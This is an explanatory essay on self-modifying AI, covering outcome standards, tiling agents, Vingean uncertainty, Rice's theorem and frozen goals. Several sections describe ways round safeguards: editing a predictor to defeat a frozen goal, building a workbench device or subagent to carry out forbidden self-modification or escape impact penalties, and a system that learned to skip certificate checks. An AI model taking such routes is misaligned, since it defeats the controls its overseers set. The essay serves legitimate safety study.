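# Whether a self-modifying AI can justify its modifications without specifying outcomes

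## The question and the terms it needs

Self-modifying AI is artificial intelligence that can change its own code, its learned parameters, or the procedures by which it learns and decides. The idea is about as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project included machines that improve themselves, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that improved machines might design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing systems, built around large models, that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows. It divides the process into four stages: the system diagnoses a limitation, generates candidate revisions, evaluates them, and installs the ones it accepts. In the recursive case, the system also applies these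 stages to the improvement procedure itself.

A self-modifying AI needs a standard for evaluating changes to itself. The standard could be based on the results a change will lead to, or on facts about the change itself, such as which code it touches, who proposed it, who approved it, and how the new version does on a test. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, have long argued that only a standard based on results will work. They reason that a system cannot foresee what more capable versions of itself will do, so it cannot approve their actions one at a time. Whether this argument works depends on the meaning of a few terms that are easy to use loosely.

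### Modification as replacement

Suppose one agent edits a line of its own program and carries on running. Another writes out a complete new program that differs in the same line, starts it, and shuts itself down. From then on the two cases are the same for every practical purpose. Self-modification can therefore count as building a successor that takes the agent's place, and "successor" can also cover a helper that the agent builds and works alongside. The gain is that "may I change in this way?" becomes "may I build this?", and building things is an act like any other. (The naturalistic principle, that changes to oneself answer to the same criterion as any other act, starts from here.)

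In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) state the equivalence formally. They pair every self-modifying act with one that looks identical from outside but modifies nothing, such as a robot only pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They then add the behaviour that the soldering would have produced to the agent's policy, its table of what to do on each observation. The resulting policy has the same outward behaviour but contains no self-modification.

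An agent's criterion of action is the condition an act must meet before the agent takes it. A self-modifying agent can rewrite this criterion because it is part of the agent's program. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes such an agent as a learner whose state includes the hypotheses it can represent, an update rule, and a layer of decisions about which self-edits to accept. An agent that controls all of these can keep performing well in the short term while later correction becomes less effective.

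### Two registers and a helper

A toy problem illustrates the choice of standard. Two registers start at 0, and an agent can write numbers into them. The agent earns $20 if the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1,000 otherwise. If it has probability p of getting the numbers right, writing earns 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average. This is positive only when p is above about 98%, so guessing is a bad idea.

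The answer is 2 and 6, but suppose the agent hasn't worked that out and is thinking of building a helper that is better at algebra.

Under an outcome standard, the agent builds the helper if it expects the registers to end up in a state worth having. It can expect this without knowing the answer. If it can show that the helper writes only pairs the helper has correctly checked, and otherwise leaves the registers alone, then the result is either $20 or $0, never the penalty.

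A list of permitted acts works poorly here. The useful list would be "write 2 in one register and 6 in the other", but anyone who could write that list wouldn't need a helper. Adding "build a helper" would permit every helper, including one that writes 3 and 5 (sum 8, product 15) and costs the agent $1,000, while leaving it off would rule out all helpers, even good ones.

A rule about code falls somewhere in between. For example, a rule might require any helper to contain a routine for checking the sum and the product. This excludes some reckless designs, but it also excludes a helper that solves x² − 8x + 12 = 0 by the usual formula and writes down the correct roots. It admits a helper that contains the routine and never runs it. A better rule would require the check to run before every write. The obvious reason to prefer that rule is its effect on the registers, and much of the later argument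 depends on whether rules about code are always preferred for their effects.

The example is small enough that a person can list the answer at a glance. It stands in for problems where nobody can.

### Successors of the same kind

An agent that builds successors may build agents that build successors, so one approval can commit it to a long chain. An agent design tiles if it approves successors of the same design, generation after generation, like a repeating pattern on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, introduced such agents, whose successors also have similar goals, as a model of self-modification. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. An earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, the earlier version would not prefer to modify the later one, relative to a stated range of possible modifications.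 A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones when the available modifications could violate those properties. They warn that a desirable property seldom tiles alone. If the argument that an agent will stay honest relies on the agent also reasoning well, then good reasoning has to tile too.

A decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of systems like itself. It is reflectively stable in some regard if it approves only successors that share that feature. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold. In the register problem, a satisficer with a threshold of an expected $15 could build another satisficer with the same threshold, but it could also build a maximiser, since a maximiser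 that nearly always earns $20 clears the threshold too. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. By contrast, an agent that values only paperclips builds only successors that value paperclips, because any other kind would make fewer.

Nobody should read "stable" as praise. The paperclip agent is reflectively stable in its goal, and people would much rather it were not.

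### Justified to whom

"Can the agent justify this change?" combines two questions: whether the change is justified by the agent's own goals and beliefs, and whether an outside observer has grounds for confidence in it. The paperclip agent has good reason, given its goals, to approve its next version, but someone watching it does not. Demski and colleagues treat an AI's trust in its later versions and a human's trust in an AI as separate applications of the same mathematics, and suggest that the human case may matter more. Their probabilities represent the agent's subjective beliefs, so a theorem that the agent trusts its successor doesn't establish that those beliefs are accurate. An agent convinced that 3 times 5 is 12 would approve the helper that writes 3 and 5, and would be justified by its own standards, even though its belief is false.

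One standard for satisfying the observer comes from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They ask for an exact understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. When the stakes are this high, they don't consider extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working to be enough. An agent's own approval could be evidence for the observer only to the extent that the observer already has reason to trust the agent's judgement.

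### What counts as specifying outcomes

An outcome specification is a goal, ranking or utility function over states or histories of the world, rather than over acts or features of a program. People use the phrase for at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The register payoffs are an explicit goal because they assign a number to every final state. An agent that can predict the final state can look up its payoff.

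A measured proxy also assigns numbers, but to a test result or a sensor reading that is supposed to track the goal. A tester that checked only the sum would pass 3 and 5. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that scores well on a reward defined over its own observations may well be one that seizes control of its observation channel, so they want a metric that evaluates what happens in the environment. A proxy can also fail without any cheating. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises a benchmark score and lowers true performance. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the starting program solves all ten but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one slow solution fast and removes another slow one. After five updates the program scores 5 and solves 5. The gate that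 accepted each update measured the benchmark score perfectly, but it could not detect the lost solutions because they had all exceeded the time limit.

Real systems mostly work with proxies of this sort, and the resulting problems can persist after the test ends. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates. The part of the system that makes improvements added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. A system that can also revise its evaluation criteria may raise its score just by changing what the score measures.

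The remaining sense is an indirect pointer, such as "what these people would endorse" or, for the registers, "whatever their owner would want in them". A pointer determines which outcomes count as good without describing them, so the agent has to find out what they are. Soares and Fallenstein think something like this is unavoidable because "beneficial" is so hard to specify concretely that designers need agents that reliably learn what to value.

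### The argument for outcomes

With the terms in place, the case for an outcome standard comes down to five premises.

1. A self-modifying agent needs a standard for its changes.
2. It cannot list in advance the changes it will make or the acts its successors will take.
3. A standard that approves particular changes or acts in advance therefore leaves most of them uncovered.
4. An agent can sometimes predict the result of running a successor when it cannot predict the successor's acts.
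5. Standards over other features, such as code, origin or approval, either fail or come down to outcomes.

Hence the standard must specify outcomes.

All five premises can be denied, some more easily than others. Someone could reject premise 1 by putting the standard outside the agent. Pu and colleagues allow for human approval within the improvement process, and an agent that waits for a person to approve every change arguably needs no view of its own about which changes are good. But it must remain disposed to wait, and the next dispute would be over whether that disposition is itself a criterion, and one the agent could edit away.

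Premise 2 depends on a successor being more capable than the agent that builds it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. But many successors are simple or tightly confined. Soares and Fallenstein themselves contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general running a whole war. Moser and colleagues describe another way to keep the list short, by capping the number of candidate changes and the running time, then simulating every candidate up to the cap. A gate can then check the whole list, but its guarantee covers only the score within the time limit.

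Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "uncovered", because a list can come with a default. If the agent may do nothing that the list leaves out, the standard covers every possible act, and the objection becomes that it forbids too much. That restriction may be worth accepting. (Moser and colleagues note that a gate which rejects every update never accepts a bad one.) A list of prohibitions has the opposite weakness, because it permits whatever its writers didn't think to prohibit. Soares and Fallenstein cite a case that would have been hard to foresee, in which an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

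The standard illustration of premise 4 is Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they could still conclude that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so, because they knew how it searched. Being unable to predict an agent's actions while being fairly confident about their results is called Vingean uncertainty.

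The doubt is about how far such confidence extends. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Their proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself and makes the verdict wrong, by performing badly if accepted and well if rejected. The theorem is compatible with Premise 4, which is limited to "sometimes". A gate that requires a checkable proof of improvement, for example, will never accept a bad update, but it will miss infinitely many good ones. Being confident about one successor is also not enough to be confident about the thousandth. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) models self-modification as any computable function that turns one program into the next, and examines whether a safety guarantee verified for the first program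 persists down the sequence.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which some writers reject outright. *Beyond Vingean Reflection* (2025), a post on a personal site, proposes that an agent should authorise changes to itself according to whether they preserve a certain core structure, without predicting outcomes. The proposal is an outline, but the position is coherent. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* presents a related but more technical position, in which a system may modify itself provided each modification carries a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the system even as it changes. Such properties could concern only the program and not what happens in the world.

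Premise 5 is also trivially true if an outcome can be a whole history of the world, because a history includes everything the agent does. The rule "never delete the checking routine" can then be written as a utility function that gives a low score to every history in which the agent deletes the routine. Any rule can be rewritten this way and so "comes down to outcomes". The premise has content only if the outcomes are ones somebody could care about apart from the rule, like the numbers in the registers.

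Someone who grants all five premises must still ask in which sense of "specify" the conclusion holds. The premises do not require an explicit utility function. An agent that judged successors by whether the registers would end up as their owner wanted would have an outcome standard, even if it did not yet know any of the numbers that belonged in the registers.

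## What can be known about a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

The argument for an outcome standard claims that an agent cannot list in advance what a more capable successor will do (premise 2), but can sometimes predict the results of the successor's acts (premise 4). These premises are in some tension, because an agent that knows too little about the acts may be unable to predict their results.

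### A character smarter than the author

The first claim goes back to a problem in fiction. An author can call a character a genius but still has to come up with the genius's ideas. The novelist Vernor Vinge planned a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge says that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

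Anyone who could name Deep Blue's move in every chess position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky points out in *Expected Creative Surprises* that perfect prediction would take more than equal skill, because the forecaster would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes.

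An agent can know a lot about a successor without being able to predict its exact choices. Yudkowsky, who plays perhaps two games of chess a year, can still guess that Garry Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. It is riskier to guess that Kasparov won't expose the queen, since he may be sacrificing it for a reason that a weak player misses. An agent could similarly know that its successor will read the registers before writing to them. But a standard that approves acts one at a time requires a complete list of the successor's acts, which the agent doesn't have.

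The same problem arises without a separate successor. Arbital describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player would refuse if it expected to spend the minute looking for a way to lose, but it cannot know in advance what it will think, since a player that already knew would not need the minute.

### The same forecast for two players

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, draws every move at random from the observer's forecast. In any position, the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

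The observer also reacts in opposite ways to surprising moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Suppose the observer knows a little chess and considers some moves less likely than others. If Deep Blue makes one of the unlikely moves, its search must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one the observer thought best. The move is probably stronger than it looks, and the observer's prospects are worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it probably picked a bad move at random.

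In the example of the two registers, suppose the agent knows that it needs two positive whole numbers with sum 8 but hasn't yet multiplied anything. Four pairs are possible: 1 and 7, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 and 4. The agent gives each pair a 25% chance of being what a competent helper will write. The competent helper earns $20. A helper that draws a pair at random from the agent's forecast has a 25% chance of earning $20 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so it loses $745 on average.

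In the chess case, a reasoner can only hold these beliefs together if it does not know all their logical consequences. Both players can see the whole board, and the moves determine the result. Someone who assigns a probability to every move in every position therefore implicitly assigns one to every complete game, which is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Adding the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins gives its overall probability of winning. If RandomBlue has the same move probabilities throughout, against the same opponent, its probability of winning must be the same. Expecting different results is then inconsistent, and a reasoner who could do the sum would have to change one forecast or the other.

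Nobody can sum the move forecasts over every possible game, because with 20 choices per turn, one side alone has about 10^52 possible sequences over 40 turns. The observer's belief about the result comes from other sources, such as Deep Blue's record or knowledge of how it searches, and the observer never reconciles that belief with the move forecasts. Yudkowsky explains that this is possible because a human player doesn't represent a joint probability distribution over entire games. In the register example, reconciling the two takes four multiplications. The agent then gives the pair 2 and 6 a probability of 100%, and the helper that draws from its forecast also writes the right pair.

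A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests treating the contrast as a case of asymmetric information. That works when the expert knows facts that the observer lacks. For example, someone who has been told the code to a safe will open it, and someone guessing probably won't. An outsider would still forecast the same digits for both, however good they were at logic. In chess, the observer can see the whole position, so the expert's advantage has to come from calculation. A real successor would probably both know more than the observer and calculate better.

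*Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, argues that believing an agent "will win somehow" is more than ignorance, because the belief can be tested even when the agent's moves can't be predicted. Its example is a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would forecast the same moves for both, having no better method than guessing the best move on the board. But a weak player who believes Kasparov is stronger can still predict that the game will end in some winning position for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would count against that belief.

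### Too many cases to list

A successor may have too many possible acts to list even if it is no cleverer than its parent, because its acts depend on what it observes. With k sensors that each read on or off, it can face 2^k different situations at any one moment. Thirty sensors give more than a billion, and three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, more than the estimated 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

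For a successor with k binary sensors, a parent that approved one act per situation would need a table with 2^k rows. With only two acts to choose from in each row, there would be 2^(2^k) possible tables. For ten sensors, that number has 309 digits.

Counting cases doesn't establish premise 2 on its own. A successor that follows the rule "stop if the first sensor is on, otherwise continue" also has 2^k cases, yet its parent can foresee every act from one line of code. The count does rule out approval case by case, so the parent needs general statements about the successor. These can specify the acts themselves when a short rule produces them, but when a long search does, they have to be about something else, such as the condition an act must meet for the search to select it.

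### One statement about every act

This leads to the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do or think. In the abstract included in *New report* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares argue that theorists should focus on formal models that reflect this principle.

In the theory of tiling agents, the principle becomes a rule about grammar. The successor's sensory information, internal states and acts may appear only inside quantifiers, which are the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". So the parent doesn't try to prove that its successor will do some named thing. For a successor S, it tries to prove a statement of this form:

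∀o ∀b (Takes(S, o, b) → Good(o, b))

For every observation o and every act b, if the successor S takes b after observing o, then b has an acceptable result. Here b stands for any act, so the statement refers to no particular one.

For the registers, the statement would be that for every x and y, if the helper writes x and y, then x + y = 8 and xy = 12. The agent could establish this by finding that the helper's program has only one instruction that writes, which runs only after both checks succeed. The helper could find its pair by algebra, by trial and error, or by a method the agent doesn't know.

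A helper that never writes anything also satisfies the statement, because there are then no acts for "for every" to cover. The statement protects the agent from the $1,000 penalty without promising it the $20. For that, the agent also needs a "there is" claim: there is a time at which the helper writes a pair. This second claim is often harder to establish, since it depends on whether the helper's search succeeds and not only on what happens to the search's output. (Matters also get harder if the helper relies on formal proofs instead of multiplication, because the parent then has to trust proofs that it hasn't seen.)

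### Small games and slow calculation

Vinge's Principle has an exception for simple domains. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so even the best possible player can only draw against them. If a successor's whole task is that simple, its parent can check everything it might do, and premise 2 is false for that successor.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* replies that every game takes place in the real world. Its example is a tic-tac-toe player that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The circuit that evolved into a makeshift radio makes the first step more plausible. But a ten-line program that looks up its moves in a table will not do any of this, as anyone can tell by reading it. The exception seems sound for successors whose design and task are both simple.

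The same Arbital page mentions that an AI may be hard to predict without being smarter than people. It may search among options that people handle badly, and surprise them while performing worse than they do overall. Surprise is therefore poor evidence of competence. An observer who doesn't know whether the opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue can't tell from one strange move whether to worry.

A reader's comment on Arbital's page about Vinge's Principle raises a different objection, that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict its exact moves. Arbital's text restricts the claim to prediction "without machine aid", but paper is not really a machine. The better reply is that the objection is consistent with the original argument, because a person who worked through the program *would* play as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly. Deep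 Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second, so a person examining one per second would need more than six years to cover what Deep Blue covered in one second.

Whether a system is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it and with what resources. *Vingean Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two characters, Bob and Alice. Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more, so he can predict her only by asking what would serve her goals. If he becomes able to calculate her behaviour, he no longer needs to think about her goals.

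Before approving a successor, a self-modifying agent could run it in full on every input the successor might ever receive. But the agent would then have already done all of the successor's thinking, which would remove most of the reason for building it. Testing the successor on a sample of inputs takes less computation but leaves the other inputs unexamined.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) looks like a more serious threat to premise 4. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Writes the right numbers in the registers" is such a property.

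*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reproduces the standard proof, which relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program P and its input, we can build a helper that runs P to the end, discards its answer, and then writes 2 and 6. The helper writes the right pair if P stops and writes nothing if P runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether a helper writes the right pair would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

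But a parent choosing a successor doesn't need to judge every possible program. It can reject the helper with P inside it because it doesn't know whether P stops, and choose a design it does understand. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It also notes that designers can build systems with proven alignment from a finite set of operations already proven aligned. Melo and colleagues want alignment to come from the architecture, and they also want a guarantee that the system always halts.

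This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it has costs.

Some properties survive when a designer combines parts. If two helpers write only checked pairs, running one after the other still produces only checked pairs. Good results don't always survive, because a routine that opens a gas valve and one that lights a flame may each be harmless alone but can cause an explosion together. The AI designing the successor may also have to pass over more capable designs because it can't understand them.

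Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A machine with k bits of memory has only 2^k states, so an observer could run it until it stopped or repeated a state. With 300 bits, that could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, so the memory limit is little help in practice.

### Goals, competence and trained networks

*Belief in Intelligence* also explains what someone needs to know to predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. This confidence depends on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. Without the belief about what the friend wants, the visitor could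 predict only that a skilled driver would reach some destination, not which one.

An agent's competence can be easier to recognise than its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders were good at moving electricity, even if they never learned what the electricity was for. A parent in that position would have reason to expect its successor to succeed without knowing what the successor was trying to do.

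Deep Blue's programmers could tell both its goal and its competence from the search algorithm they had written. This is harder with a trained neural network, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the network's outputs score well, and nobody writes a goal into the parameters that an engineer could later look up.

Modern chess engines are only partly open to inspection. As commenters on *Expected Creative Surprises* discuss, engines such as AlphaZero and Stockfish 13 use neural networks, which are largely black boxes, to evaluate positions inside a larger program that looks ahead through possible moves. An engineer can tell from that program that the engine is searching for good positions, even without understanding why the network rates one position above another. Much less of the goal can be inspected when a network chooses acts directly, without such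 a program. One commenter on *Vingean Agency* doubts that even a complete view of a system's internals would be enough, since a large model may have no shorter description, and running it may be the only way to find out what it does.

An observer can instead rely on behaviour, as Kasparov's opponents did. If a system's past actions have all led to the same kind of result, the observer can guess that this result is its goal and expect more of the same. But different goals can produce the same record. A helper that aims for the right pair behaves identically to one that aims for whichever pair the tester will accept, until the tester makes a mistake. Good measurements from which to build such a record are also scarce. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen (2026) identifies measurement of self-improvement at a standard fit for governance as the field's most neglected niche.

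Premise 4 is therefore better supported for Deep Blue than for a trained network. A long record is decent evidence about a network that keeps doing the same work in the same conditions, but weaker evidence about a more capable successor, which may have options its predecessors never had.

Sometimes people can avoid the question of goals by checking the result directly. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map is invertible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant. In July 2026, mathematicians using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao writes out the map and shows how quickly a reader can verify it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same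 place, so it has no inverse.

The map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture was harder to find than to check. Its polynomials have degree seven, and making the determinant constant means satisfying about 1,300 equations, while a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

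Explanations of the map came later. Tao derives it from the multiplication of simpler polynomials, but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains from simple properties which terms appear in the map, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. None of the checking depended on these explanations or on knowing what Fable was trying to do.

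That is a very favourable case, because the result was a formula that people could test before relying on it. Many plans cannot be tested this way. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century. The person wants a cooler house and would recognise one on walking in, but does not know enough physics to tell from the sketch that the machine would work. They would have to switch it on to find out, which is riskier with a successor because it might not let anyone switch it off.

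## Why changes to oneself are judged by their consequences

An agent that can predict its successor's results can judge changes to its own program by those results, just as it judges its other acts. A separate, stricter rule for self-modification might still work better, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue against one in their paper on tiling agents. Under their naturalistic principle, the agent's program is part of the world, so rewriting it is an act with effects like any other, and the agent should judge it by the same criterion.

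In their example, someone who wants a road to a certain city could attach stronger arms to their own body and lift the paving stones into place, or build a creature with similar goals and stronger arms to do the work instead. Both plans matter to that person for the same reason, which is that they affect whether the road gets built.

### Rewriting as an ordinary act

The principle starts from the physical fact that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle change its own source code (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*). For example, a robot that can use a screwdriver can open its own case.

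In most formal models of general AI, the agent receives observations and takes actions, but none of its actions can change the program that chooses them. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, follow earlier researchers in comparing this to Cartesian dualism, the idea that the mind is a non-physical substance outside the body. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, includes the assumption that the agent's future versions will keep maximising expected utility, but an agent made of ordinary hardware has to find out whether its future versions will.

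In the model that Fallenstein and Soares use instead, each act specifies two things: what the agent does outside, such as moving an arm, and what internal state it will be in afterwards. Leaving the code alone is one of the options, so the agent has to choose that too. Suppose that the agent has observed o, and that act a would leave it with the policy π′. The expected utility of a is then

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

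The sum runs over everything the agent might observe next. P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′, π′(o′) is what the new policy would do in response, and EU′ is how good that response would be. The first term covers the possibility, marked ∗, that the agent can no longer observe and act, for example because someone has removed its circuit board.

In the example of the two registers, with their $20 prize and $1,000 penalty, suppose the agent can pay $2 to install a routine that finds a pair, checks it and writes it. The installation has a 1% chance of wrecking the machine and leaving random numbers in the registers. Installing is worth 0.99 × 18 − 0.01 × 1,002, or $7.80, and doing nothing is worth $0, so the agent installs the routine. If the chance of wrecking the machine is 2%, installing is worth −$2.40 and the agent declines. The agent is quite careful about changing itself, even though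 it has no special rule about such changes.

Mistakes in self-modification last, but they don't need a special rule, because a calculation of consequences already includes the future. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the motives of self-improving systems, describes these lasting effects in the published transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A more efficient algorithm improves a system's performance forever, while a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly, from its current perspective, for its entire future. The same calculation applies to an agent's own code and to a helper's. A fault that costs $1 a day costs $3,650 over ten years in either one.

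I don't think that settles it, because a bad rewrite can also damage whatever would have detected the mistake. If an agent breaks its own arithmetic, it may approve the next ten changes because its sums are wrong. People who know they misjudge some kind of decision often do better with a rule that allows no exceptions, and the same could be true of an agent. Still, the agent would adopt the rule because it expected better results, and it would have the same reason to apply the rule to anything else that could do the damage, such as a helper working on its hardware.

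### Where the agent ends

A stricter rule for internal changes needs a definition of "internal". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of a newly bought processor. It might become part of the agent when the agent pays for it, when it arrives, when someone plugs it in, or when it first runs the agent's code.

If the processor counts as part of the agent only once someone plugs it in, the agent can load any program onto it beforehand under the looser rule and then connect it. If it counts from the moment of payment, a supplier who updates its software in the warehouse has modified the agent, and the strict rule has to cover the supplier. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving AI may eventually try to spread itself over many computers, with no single entity acting as the agent. There may then be no physical boundary between the agent and its environment.

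The boundary is no clearer in software. Omohundro imagines a system that is forbidden to change its source code and so develops an "interpreted layer" of instructions that the fixed code carries out. In the extreme case, the protected program could be a single line, "open the file called plan and follow its instructions." Changing the file could then completely change the system's behaviour without altering that line. Existing systems are partly like this, since the standing instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment needed no change to a model's parameters.

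A designer could draw a precise boundary, such as "these 40 files on this machine", and it could be useful without being philosophically satisfying. But everything outside it, including the file called plan, would then come under the looser rule.

### Freezing the goal

One natural candidate for the strict rule is to hard-wire the goal, so that the agent may rewrite anything except the code that states it. An agent usually has reasons to preserve its goal anyway, but hard-wiring is supposed to work even without them. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that this code has an effect only through the parts of the agent that read it, so the designer has to freeze those parts too.

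Suppose a protected file contains the register payoffs. A second part of the program predicts which numbers each act will put in the registers, and a third picks the act whose predicted numbers have the highest payoff. Somebody then edits the predictor so that it predicts the act "write 3 and 5" will put 2 and 6 in the registers, and every other act will leave them at 0. The protected file correctly assigns $20 to 2 and 6, so the agent writes 3 and 5 and loses $1,000.

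The trick works for any replacement goal. The edited predictor first computes which act is best for the new goal, then reports an excellent result for that act and a mediocre one for the rest. The old goal remains unchanged in its file but no longer affects which act the agent chooses.

Freezing the predictor as well would stop this, but the designer would also have to freeze the sensors, memory and arithmetic it relies on. An agent with a frozen predictor also can't improve its understanding of the world, which is a large part of the reason to want self-improvement. The designer would instead have to allow edits that make predictions more accurate and forbid edits that make them too optimistic. Accuracy is not fully an outcome standard, since a prediction can be accurate about things nobody wants. But checking accuracy requires comparing predictions with what happens, which protecting the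 goal file doesn't do.

Hard-wiring has some practical value. Operating systems already make certain code harder to change by running it at a privilege level that ordinary programs can't reach, which protects well against accidents. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together only one time in ten thousand. This calculation no longer holds when a capable system searches for a way past both, because the search picks out the cases in which they fail together. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an intelligent system will treat such barriers as more problems to solve, and will work hard on them if it has enough to gain.

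### The outside device

Suppose the designer has somehow drawn the boundary and listed every part that needs protection. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff have a further objection, which concerns the gap between two criteria. Let G be the agent's goal and R an extra restriction on internal changes, such as "the checking routine stays as it is". The agent then uses

- for an external act: the act leads to G
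- for an internal act: the act leads to G and R

A rewrite m that leads to G but removes the checking routine fails as an internal act, because it violates R. But the agent could also build a device on the workbench that will open the agent's case and carry out m. Building the device, which we can call d, is an external act, so it only has to lead to G. It does, because d results in m and m leads to G. The agent therefore approves d and ends up with the code that the strict rule was meant to forbid.

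The agent can find this plan just by searching for plans that lead to G, without resenting the rule or intending to evade it. If m would save $5 of computing time and the device costs $1 to build, the plan is worth $4, and an agent that compares plans by their results will prefer it to leaving the code alone.

Omohundro had made a less formal version of the argument in 2008. He imagined a system designed to "feel nauseous" when it changed itself, and predicted that it would build proxy agents to do the modified computations instead.

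Impact measures, which are penalties meant to discourage an AI from having large side effects, have a related gap. One such measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve various other goals, partly to keep it from accumulating power. The essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can undermine such penalties by building a subagent. The penalty depends on what the original agent could achieve, so the subagent's power may not count.

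How much this matters depends on the system. A program with no workbench, money or network connection can't build the device, and one that is bad at planning may never think of it. People can also watch the workbench. A split standard could hold for a long time under these conditions, and it also offers a way around a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proofs. But the rule would then be effective because of the confinement, and a self-improving agent tends to get better at finding such devices.

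### Successors with added requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff admit that the single criterion "the act leads to G" has a drawback. It doesn't prevent a successor from acquiring new aims, which a rule against changing the goal would at least do if it worked.

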